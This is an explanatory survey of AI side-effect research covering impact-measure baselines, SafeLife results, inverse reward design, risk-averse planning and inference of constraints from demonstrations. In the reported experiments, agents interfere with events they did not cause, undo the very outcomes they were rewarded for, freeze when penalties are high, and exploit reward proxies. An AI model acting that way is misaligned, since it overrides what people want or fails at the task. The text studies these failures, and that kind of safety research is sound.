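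Every impact measure needs a baseline, and each common baseline can reward strange behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent resists changes it didn't cause, as Amodei and colleagues warned. In their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the original state could not be restored once the customer had eaten it. TurnTrout calls an agent clingy if it stops other people's effects as well as its own, and he considered this the most serious flaw in whitelisting.

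A penalty can compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, but it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

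A stepwise baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped it. The agent is then penalized for rescuing the vase only once, at the moment of the rescue, so it has no reason to put the vase back. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility performed well in the sushi and vase tests, and in a third test where the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) later used the same baseline and penalized only changes for the worse.

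But doing nothing isn't always harmless. If the agent is driving on a winding road, skipping an action means a crash. Coffee in the car would spill in the crash anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it now. The 2020 paper on future tasks describes a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the robot is outside, the default already includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

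The 2020 paper therefore returns to a baseline in which the agent had never acted, so that the agent has an incentive to close the door. But whether the agent closes the door or puts the vase back on the belt, it undoes a consequence of its own earlier action and brings the world back to what it would have been without the agent. People want the door closed but don't want the vase put back because of what they value, and a comparison with inaction doesn't include that information.

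The paper's results show how much the baseline matters. Each figure is the average number of unwanted events per episode, meaning interference in the sushi world and side effects in the other worlds. In the coin worlds, the agent can wedge boxes against the walls while collecting coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
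| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the last world, which is still tiny compared with a kitchen. The neural network could handle that world and prevented about two thirds of the side effects. The researchers also proved that the version with a baseline gives no incentive to interfere, but only for deterministic environments.

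The two papers set the strength of the penalty differently, which affects how far we should trust their scores. The relative reachability paper chose the strength that gave the best result on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer who doesn't know which effects matter has no such measure. The future tasks paper used the largest strength that still let the agent do its task, which a designer could do in practice.

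### What happened in SafeLife

SafeLife is a harder test for these methods because its green patterns are fragile, disturbances spread, and some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. Its designers, Wainwright and Eckersley, also separated training from testing. A generator supplies training levels, 100 fixed levels of each type are reserved for testing, and nobody may train an agent on the side-effect score. That score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent.

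In still levels where the agent had to create patterns, a moderate penalty on departures from the starting state lowered the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21, but it also lowered the share of the task completed from 0.48 to 0.42. In levels with spawners where the agent had to remove patterns, adding a weaker penalty raised the disturbance of the yellow cells from 0.09, roughly the level of random noise, to 0.91. The agents showed the clingy behaviour, destroying new growth to restore the starting state, and the average episode lasted 988 steps instead of 131.

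In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a tenth of the moderate penalty cut the share of completed levels from 64 to 7 percent and did not reduce harm to the green patterns.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to the same game. Random goals defined over whole screens would have been too hard to learn, so they had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each observation into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent first learned to increase this number, and was then penalized whenever an action changed its ability to do so.

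Even a penalty based on one arbitrary goal reduced side effects in all four tasks. In levels with spawners, agents with this penalty earned 111 percent of the reward of ordinary agents and caused 39 percent of their side effects. They caused 28 percent as many side effects as ordinary agents in the easiest creation task and 63 percent as many in a version with more green cells, where they earned less reward than ordinary agents. When the task was to remove patterns, they prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. Agents with the simple starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than these agents in two of the three still tasks, but they earned less reward, and with spawners they usually earned none.

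Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the achievable score for a wide range of goals, so the score for almost any goal will reflect the damage. That would explain why one goal is enough, but not why using four or eight made the results worse, which surprised them. Results also varied with the set of levels used for training, and the agents stopped moving if λ was too high.

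For these main results, the researchers generated eight levels per run and both trained and scored the agents on them, so the percentages don't show whether the method works on an unfamiliar level. In a further experiment on the easiest task, the researchers varied the number of training levels and in one setting used a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but even with the worst version of the penalty in this comparison, agents caused fewer than they did with ordinary training. This is decent evidence that the penalty helps in new layouts, though all the levels still came from one generator and the thing worth protecting was always a pattern of green cells.

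Impact measures face other difficulties in larger settings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that they remain limited to simple worlds such as grids because they require the agent to fully observe the state. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write that attainable utility preservation requires solving a planning problem for every auxiliary goal and offers no principled way to choose λ. They adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the goals with scores from a group of overseers.

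### An impact measure as a fallback

An impact measure can also support a learned penalty instead of replacing it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that their future-task reward could serve as a prior, a starting assumption that human feedback then revises. They did not test this, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let f be the penalty from the impact measure, m the average penalty in people's answers about this kind of effect, n the number of those answers, and k the number of answers that the fallback is worth. The combined penalty is

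(kf + nm) / (k + n)

Suppose the robot can't remove tracks from wet varnish, so the impact measure gives them a penalty of 6, and let k be 2. With no answers about varnish, the robot uses 6 instead of a prediction determined by the arbitrary surface codes. If people then tell it eight times that the tracks don't matter, because someone is about to sand the floor, the penalty falls to 1.2.

This works only if the robot's model includes tracks in varnish, since an impact measure, like any other penalty, can't account for features missing from the model. The robot also has to recognize that n is zero. If it mistakes varnish for tiles, it will count hundreds of approving answers about tiles and not use the fallback.

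### Reading preferences from the state of the room

The room itself may contain evidence about an unjudged object. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually been acting in a place before the agent arrives. As Turner and colleagues summarize the reasoning, if a vase is still standing, people must have gone out of their way to avoid it, so the agent should too.

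Suppose the owner has crossed the room 20 times by a direct path that runs close to the vase, and the vase is still intact. An owner who didn't care about the vase would break it with probability 0.2 on each crossing, and one who did care would never break it. The vase would survive 20 crossings by an owner who didn't care with probability 0.8 to the power 20, or about 1.2 percent. If the robot initially thought both kinds of owner equally likely, it should now be about 99 percent sure that the owner cares. It can use this as the probability of harm when it applies the action threshold, without having to ask the owner.

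The evidence is much weaker for things that are new to the room as well as to the robot. If the vase arrived yesterday and the owner has crossed the room once, a careless owner would have left it intact 80 percent of the time, so the robot's confidence rises only from 50 to 56 percent. The method is most informative about fragile things in places people often pass through. An old vase on a high shelf that nobody passes provides no evidence, because it would have survived even if the owner were careless.

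The method also assumes that the room is the way people want it. A stain may still be on the carpet because the owner has no time to clean it, and a broken chair may stand in the hall because it is too heavy to move. An agent that overestimates people's control over the room will protect both. Like Zhang and colleagues' rule, the method works on a given list of features, so it can't infer a preference about varnish if varnish isn't listed.

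In a revised version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in environments that change by themselves, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. For example, a full fruit bowl is good evidence that somebody wanted fruit in it, but an agent that concludes the bowl should stay full will interfere with anyone who wants to take an apple.

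## Inferring what the training environment left undetermined

A hand-written reward function is evidence about what people want, just as the state of a room is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. The robot later finds lava between itself and the target. If it takes her reward literally, it drives into the lava, because the reward doesn't penalize lava.

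Inverse reward design instead treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wanted in the environment she had in mind. That environment contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't infer from her reward that she doesn't mind lava.

### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. It also assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If Alice really wants the weights w, the probability that she writes the weights w̃ is

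P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp( β w·φ̃ )

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and M is the training environment. φ̃ lists how many cells of each kind the robot would cross, on average, if it planned with w̃ in M. It might be 9 dirt cells, 1 grass cell, 1 target and 0 lava cells. Multiplying each count by its true weight and adding the results gives w·φ̃, the real value of that behaviour to Alice. β measures how good a designer she is: at β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a high β she nearly always writes one of the best.

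Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each candidate w after the robot has seen Alice's reward:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp( β w·φ̃ ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the candidate's probability beforehand, and the result is the posterior. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards Alice could have written, where φ is the counts each reward would produce. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave every route 100 extra points would seem to explain Alice's choice very well. Dividing by Z(w) cancels this advantage because the candidate raises the scores of all her other options by the same amount.

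The lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every φ that goes into Z(w), because the map has no lava for the robot to cross, whatever the reward. Lava's weight is therefore always multiplied by zero. Two candidates that differ only in that weight get the same likelihood, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. If lava's weight is independent of the others in the prior, the robot remains exactly as uncertain about it as before.

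Suppose the prior makes lava's weight equally likely to be −10, 0 or +2, and a short cut across one lava cell saves 4 steps that cost 1 point each. For comparison, imagine that Alice's training map had contained this short cut, and that she chose a reward that sent the robot across it over one that sent it around. If the true weight were −10, crossing would be 6 points worse than going around. With β = 1, she would have made that choice with probability

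exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + 1) ≈ 0.2%

compared with 98.2 percent for a weight of 0 and 99.8 percent for +2. The posterior depends heavily on the map:

| Lava's weight | No lava on the training map | Short cut across lava on the training map |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| +2 | 33.3% | 50.3% |

A robot that has only Alice's reward, and no record of where she tested it, can't tell which column applies.

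In practice Z(w) is very hard to compute, because Alice could have written any of an enormous number of rewards and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other sums over possible routes, which amounts to treating Alice's reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces. The same reasoning therefore applies to penalties learned from demonstrations. If nobody came near any lava while demonstrating, the demonstrations don't determine lava's weight either.

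### Averages and worst cases

A posterior doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. The weights −10, 0 and +2 average about −2.7, so an agent that maximizes expected reward values the short cut at 4 − 2.7 = 1.3 points and crosses the lava. It behaves exactly like an agent that is certain the weight is −2.7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning instead. They sample candidate weights from the posterior, score each route by its worst result under those weights, and choose the route with the highest score. In the worst case, the short cut is worth 4 − 10 = −6 points, so this agent takes the detour. It would still cross the lava if that saved more than 10 steps, so the rule is less strict than default-deny.

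There are two ways to take the worst case. An agent can look for the single candidate that is worst for the whole route (ξ stands for a route):

choose ξ to maximize minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

or it can pick the worst candidate afresh at every step:

choose ξ to maximize Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

where wᵢ is the i-th sampled candidate and sₜ is the state at step t. Suppose one candidate gives lava −10 and ice +2, while another gives lava +2 and ice −10. A route across one cell of each scores −8 under either candidate, so the whole-route rule accepts it if it saves 9 steps. The per-step rule charges the robot 10 for the lava and another 10 for the ice, though no candidate penalizes both, and it rejects the route.

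The per-step rule was nevertheless much more reliable in the researchers' preliminary tests. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of candidates. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, each harmful with probability one third. The whole-route rule needs a candidate in which all three are harmful, and a sample of ten has only a 31 percent chance of including one. The per-step rule needs each terrain to be harmful in at least one of the ten candidates, which has a 95 percent chance of happening.

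### The reference point

Worst-case planning has a less obvious problem. Suppose the robot must choose between two routes, and only two candidates, A and B, remain. The table shows the raw scores, then the same scores relative to each route in turn.

| Scores measured against | Left route under A, B | Right route under A, B | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, 2 | 5, 4 | Right |
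| The left route | 0, 0 | −3, +2 | Left |
| The right route | +3, −2 | 0, 0 | Right |

A worst-case planner picks whichever route serves as the reference point, because that route's score is then certain. An agent that averages the candidates picks the left route whatever the reference point, because that route is ahead by half a point in every row. The zero point of a reward is usually arbitrary, so a designer who uses worst-case planning has to choose a reference point deliberately, much as the designer of an impact measure has to choose a baseline.

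Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for scoring routes. The first always gives the initial state a score of zero, so the agent tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. The second gives the average feature counts from training a score of zero, so the agent tends to repeat the kind of route it would have taken in training. The third compares each route with all the other routes available. The training counts worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for a familiar kind of route to exist. They would be less useful in a building with no familiar floor.

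*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) shows the effect in a small grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walked only on white cells, which left the penalty for red ones uncertain. An agent that maximized its score in the worst cases took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a high penalty and the short cut avoided some of them. An equally cautious agent that measured its score against the demonstrator's avoided red cells entirely. If white cells carry a high penalty, the demonstrator loses points too, so that possibility no longer favours the short cut.

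Another option is to minimize regret, as in the maze experiments, but measured against the best plan for each candidate. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the feedback. For planning, their loss is regret. In the lava example, crossing has a regret of 6 if the weight is −10. The detour also has a regret of 6 if the weight is +2, because the robot has given up 4 saved steps and a bonus of 2. Tossing a coin between the two gives the smallest worst-case expected regret, which is 3, but few owners would want a robot to decide at random whether to cross lava. A missed bonus adds as much regret as damage of the same size, so regret suits a side-effect penalty only if the candidates reflect how much worse the damage is.

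Lazzati and Metelli also use the worst-case loss to judge whether the feedback is good enough. In the lava example, every plan has a possible regret above 1. If the owner sets the limit at 1, either the robot needs more feedback or the owner has to raise the limit. Their algorithm covers a narrower problem, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They compared robots that took the written reward literally with robots that used the posterior to plan for the worst case, measuring how often each kind entered at least one lava cell.

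In the simplest version, the robot had a separate yes-or-no feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors each classified every cell as grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agreed in training, so, as with the blue vase, the training maps gave no way to tell which sensor's features the reward should depend on. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors classified as a target. In both versions, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava.

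These versions are unrealistic because someone has already given the robot a feature that distinguishes lava. In a harder version, the robot received no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, with values of −0.2, 0.1 and 1. The robot still mostly avoided lava.

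For example, suppose the robot measures brightness and heat, and every training cell is cold. Training determines the weight on brightness but not the weight on heat. Lava is hot, so its predicted reward varies widely between candidate reward functions, and a worst-case planner avoids it without having any concept of lava. Without a heat sensor, the robot couldn't tell lava from equally bright dirt.

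Results were much weaker, for both the literal robot and inverse reward design, when the written reward depended only on a classifier's label for each cell: dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it gave each lava cell one of these three, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell on a map as a target. Inverse reward design was still limited to linear rewards on the 50 numbers, but the behaviour it was used to explain now depended on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. Many real robots use a classifier in this way, so this is probably the most relevant of the four tests.

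Lavaland is better evidence about new kinds of things than most of the experiments described so far, which only rearranged familiar ones. But its measure counts only lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Lava also covered only 5% of the map, so there was usually a way around it.

### What the candidates have to include

The researchers pointed out that a risk-averse robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. If lava's true weight is +2, a robot that takes the detour loses 6 points, and this false alarm can persist, as others can. They expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

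Inverse reward design also needs something close to the true reward among its candidates. The researchers warn that this would fail if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values and the candidates were linear. A simple calculation shows how badly. Take a pure yellow target, pure green grass and pure red lava. Yellow is red plus green, so in a linear model without an intercept the reward for red equals the reward for yellow minus the reward for green. If training has settled that targets are worth 1 and grass −0.2, every remaining candidate gives lava

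1 − (−0.2) = +1.2

The candidates all agree, so the robot has no uncertainty to be cautious about. It would treat lava as better than the target.

The range of the prior matters just as much. If the candidate weights for lava had been −3, 0 and +2, the short cut would be worth 4 − 3 = 1 point in the worst case, and the cautious robot would cross. The data can't correct the range because they contain nothing about lava. Someone still has to decide how bad an unknown thing might be, though one decision can cover many of them.

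*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines the set of plausible rewards by a minimum correlation with the proxy and trains agents against the whole set. This approach doesn't need a full prior. But if the correlation is calculated only over familiar states, the value a candidate reward gives to lava doesn't affect the correlation, and some other limit has to determine how harmful lava could be.

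Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward led to behaviour in training that the designer would really approve of, but this assumption can fail too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which concerns a different technique, reports a study with two human participants in which some rewards produced by repeated automatic redesign scored well on benchmarks but led to unnatural or even harmful behaviour. If nobody looked beyond the score, a robot that treated such a reward as evidence of good behaviour would draw the wrong conclusion even about familiar terrain.

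### How much caution

Brown and colleagues think that it is often too conservative to avoid every patch of red floor in case it is lava. A self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to lose. Their method lets the designer choose a point between averaging and worst-case planning by maximizing

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average score in the worst cases)

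where λ is between 0 and 1, and the worst cases might be the worst 5 percent of the posterior. This second average is called the conditional value at risk. For the short cut across lava, the average is 1.33 and the worst cases are all −6, so the agent crosses only if λ is above about 0.82.

They also tried the method on a factory problem in which neglecting an ageing machine is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With λ at 1 the agent never replaced any parts, and with λ at 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines. Settings in between slightly lowered the average return but made the worst losses much smaller. The method doesn't determine which setting is right, and a household robot might need a different one for varnish than for dust.

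A cruder approach is to subtract the variance of the possible rewards from their average. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, compared this with per-step worst-case planning and got the best balance from subtracting the variance once. Subtracting 100 times the variance made the agent stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", where the agent values certainty so highly that it neglects its goal and might even prefer a certainly harmful action to a probably good one.

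Subtracting variance also penalizes outcomes that are better than expected. Suppose lava's weight is equally likely to be 0, +2 or +10. The short cut is then better under all three weights, so a worst-case planner takes it. It is worth 8 points on average, but the variance is about 18.7, so an agent that subtracts the variance values the short cut at −10.7 and goes around.

### Mud and other new features

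*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied similar ideas to a wheeled robot in a simulated village. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. The robot then had to cross areas with mud. The researchers compared a standard method, which finds a single best-fitting reward, with two versions of their own method. One version started from a nearly uniform prior and the other from a prior that encoded a known ranking of the terrains. Results are averages over five runs.

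| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route in mud, standard method | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Share of route in mud, uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of route in mud, informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Path length, standard method | 327 | 267 | 465 |
| Path length, uniform prior | 336 | 436 | 455 |
| Path length, informed prior | 343 | 431 | 493 |

The standard method left the weight for mud at its initial value of zero, because nothing in the demonstrations could change it. Grass had a weight of −0.30, so the robot preferred mud to grass. Both new versions avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios, though their routes were more than 60 percent longer in one of those two.

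This success seems to have come from the prior rather than from risk aversion. The robot was supposed to use the lowest possible weight for a terrain if its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.99, and the average weight otherwise. Its uncertainty about mud was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so it used the average in both cases. The allowed weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5, while the demonstrations had put asphalt at the maximum of 1, so the prior made mud look worse than asphalt. With a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, mud would have received −2, but so would grass, which the robot had seen. The experiment is good evidence for having a sensible prior about unseen terrain, but it didn't test the worst-case rule. The robot also needed a feature for mud before it encountered any, and the simulator supplied perfect terrain labels.

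Liampas lets new features appear over time, building on *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which has a person compare candidate reward functions in one training environment. Liampas repeats the comparisons over batches of environments that the agent encounters in deployment, and carries the posterior from each batch to the next. The main test of novelty used six batches of five grids, with two questions per batch. Each batch switched on features that had been zero in all the earlier ones. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 posterior updates, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. While the agent was still very uncertain, risk-averse planning cut the variance of its rewards almost by half.

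Each batch involves ten updates, so the agent had reached optimal performance by about the end of the fourth batch. The features reserved for the last two batches had not yet appeared, so it can't have learned their weights from experience. The agent was probably choosing from a fixed set of complete reward functions, so once the familiar features had identified one function, that function also supplied the weights of the unseen features. A household robot has no list of complete preferences that includes the right one. The questions were also all answered by a program that had access to the true reward, whereas a person would have had to compare the behaviours that several reward functions produce in each grid.

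### Posteriors for larger problems

Most of these methods must solve many planning problems, which limits them to small worlds or short lists of candidates. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each action, along with its uncertainty, and then calculating the rewards from those values. It is the first method of this kind to learn a posterior over rewards from raw images. It scored 19.7 in the video game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that gives no posterior.

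The experiment measured the effect of caution in 100 random grids of 64 cells each, with demonstrations that covered at most 25 cells. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best plan under the true reward. The worst cases are the worst 10 percent of an accurate reference posterior, calculated with a much slower sampling method.

| Plan | Score under true reward | Average over posterior | Worst cases |
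|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan under the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Reference posterior, averaging | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Reference posterior, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Neural network, averaging | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Neural network, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

A cautious agent would reject the plan that is actually best, because that plan passes through cells nobody demonstrated and so looks very bad in the worst cases. Risk-averse planning with the accurate posterior raised the worst-case score slightly without reducing the true score. With the network's posterior, it barely raised the worst-case score, and the true score fell by about 4 points, roughly the size of the statistical noise.

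Caution made a much larger difference with an older neural method whose posterior was overconfident. Its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward for only 52 percent of cells. Averaging over that posterior gave a true score of −22.2, worse than random behaviour, and risk-averse planning raised it to 36.7. The new network's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward 90 percent of the time, but this was measured in grids like those it was trained on. In larger problems, the network learns its uncertainty only from the states in its data. For a state unlike any of them, it has to extrapolate both the reward and the uncertainty, and it is not guaranteed to return to the prior as the exact calculation does for lava.

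## Measuring a learned penalty's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations

An agent can be unsure about a side effect because its data are noisy or because it has too little data. Suppose a robot estimates a 50 percent chance that people mind it parking on the doormat. If it has asked 100 people and half objected, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and another hundred answers would leave the estimate near 50 percent. If it has asked nobody and started from an even guess, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a handful of answers could change the estimate a lot. Only epistemic uncertainty shows that the agent is outside its experience, so the robot needs to store more than the 50 percent figure, which is the same in both cases.

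### Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations

Much of the work on this problem comes from inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers what a demonstrator was avoiding. The agent knows the task reward and assumes the demonstrator earned as much of it as some unknown constraints allowed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop. The agent plans the best route under its current constraints, compares it with the demonstrator's, and forbids places that only its own route passed through. It repeats this until the two routes match.

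Many versions give a route τ this probability:

P(τ | C) = exp( r(τ) ) / Z(C) if C permits τ, and 0 otherwise

Here r(τ) is the route's task reward, C is a set of prohibitions, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(r) over every route that C permits. Each new prohibition removes routes from this sum, which makes the remaining routes more likely. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on a greedy algorithm that starts with no prohibitions and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the demonstrations.

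In the earlier example, a person walks 12 steps around a rug instead of 8 across it. Suppose there is also a 20-step route over wet varnish, and each step subtracts 1 point. With no prohibitions, the probability of the person's choice is 1.8 percent. Prohibiting the rug raises it to 99.97 percent. Prohibiting the varnish as well raises it to 100 percent, but the algorithm would normally stop before adding this second prohibition because the gain is so small.

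Demonstrations are therefore informative only about places that a better route would have crossed. In a house, that leaves most of the floor unjudged, and repeating the same trip doesn't help much. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) shows this limit with 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world. The first few constraints the algorithm inferred sharply raised the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the fifth was also correct. For the sixth, the algorithm failed to find the constraints outside the demonstrated area and wrongly picked one on the edge of that area.

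### Keeping every explanation

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, keep a posterior over constraints instead of a single best guess. Each candidate C marks every state as allowed or forbidden, and Bayes' rule gives its probability:

P(C | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | C) P(C)

If the robot starts with a 50 percent probability that each surface is forbidden, one demonstration of the 12-step route raises the probability for the rug to 98.2 percent. The probability for the varnish hardly changes, like the weight of lava in inverse reward design. It is still 50.0 percent after one demonstration and only 50.1 percent after ten.

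The robot can still discard this uncertainty when it turns the posterior into a plan, if it uses only the most probable set of prohibitions. In this example, that set forbids the varnish, but it is only 0.03 percent more probable than the set that allows the varnish. Averaging over the candidate sets preserves the 50 percent probability that the varnish is forbidden.

The number of candidates doubles with each added state, so a grid of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ of them. The method therefore samples candidates. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, researchers have mainly validated it in worlds with discrete states. One advantage is that it can learn from partial demonstrations and even from disconnected pairs of states and actions, as reported in the Berkeley thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*.

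### Counting approvals

For larger problems, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each state and action its own distribution. They write φ(s, a) for the extent to which action a is allowed in state s, from 0 to 1, and use 1 − φ as the cost. A neural network with two outputs supplies the parameters α and β of a Beta distribution over φ:

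φ(s, a) ~ Beta(α, β)

One can read α − 1 as the number of approvals and β − 1 as the number of objections. The mean is α/(α + β). The 5 percent quantile is the value that φ exceeds with 95 percent probability.

| Evidence | Distribution | Mean | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 approval | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 19 approvals | Beta(20, 1) | 0.95 | 0.86 |
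| 19 approvals, 1 objection | Beta(20, 2) | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 50 approvals, 50 objections | Beta(51, 51) | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The first and last rows show the two robots at the doormat. Their means are identical, but the quantile is far lower for the robot that has asked nobody. Using the quantile also means that a robot must collect approvals before it is permitted to act. A robot that requires a 5 percent quantile of at least 0.8 needs 13 approvals without an objection, and one that requires 0.99 needs 298.

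Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on this quantile. They interpret φ(τ) as the share of people who would judge a whole run τ safe. The designer picks a confidence level λ, and the agent uses

φ*(τ) = the (1 − λ) quantile of Beta(α₁, α₂)

The aim is to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. The constraint should be very strict when there are few demonstrations, and it can relax as more are collected. If the resulting plan earns too little reward, the designer can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level λ.

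A network produces the counts by comparing the new run with each demonstration and adding, each time, a fraction of an approval and a fraction of an objection. Both fractions should be small for a run unlike any demonstration. But the network learns to make this comparison from the same limited data, and its training favours high quantiles on the demonstrated runs, so nothing guarantees small counts for wet varnish. Liu and colleagues' Beta method has a similar weakness. It includes a term that pulls each distribution towards the prior, but only at states and actions in the training data, so elsewhere α and β are extrapolated, just as a fitted penalty is.

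### Violation rates

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues has five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. Four of the robots earn reward by moving, and the fifth balances a pole. Each robot has an invisible boundary that it must not cross. In one highway task, the car must stay below 40 metres per second, and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other cars. The surrounding vehicles come from recordings of real traffic, but the demonstrations come from programs trained with the true constraint, because nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers follow.

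The table shows how often agents broke the constraint in 100 test runs. One comparison method learns a single best constraint. The other trains a classifier to recognize demonstrated behaviour and subtracts a penalty from the reward for any other behaviour.

| Task | Single best constraint | Classifier penalty | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 2% |
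| Pendulum | 73% | 100% | 39% |
| Walker | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 42% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 14% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 19% | 31% |

The Beta method beat the single best constraint in six of the seven tasks. The classifier penalty often produced fewer violations, but on the highway it earned much less reward, scoring −17.0 on the distance task compared with 4.6 for the Beta method. A violation rate of 31 percent, which occurred even though all the demonstrations obeyed the rule, would be unacceptable in a real car. Violations rose significantly when some demonstrations broke the rule.

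Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues used the same seven tasks with random noise in the robots' movements. At 70 percent confidence, violations during training fell below 30 percent for every simulated robot except the pendulum. At 80 percent confidence, the walker's violations fell below 20 percent with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and its reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence level from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward.

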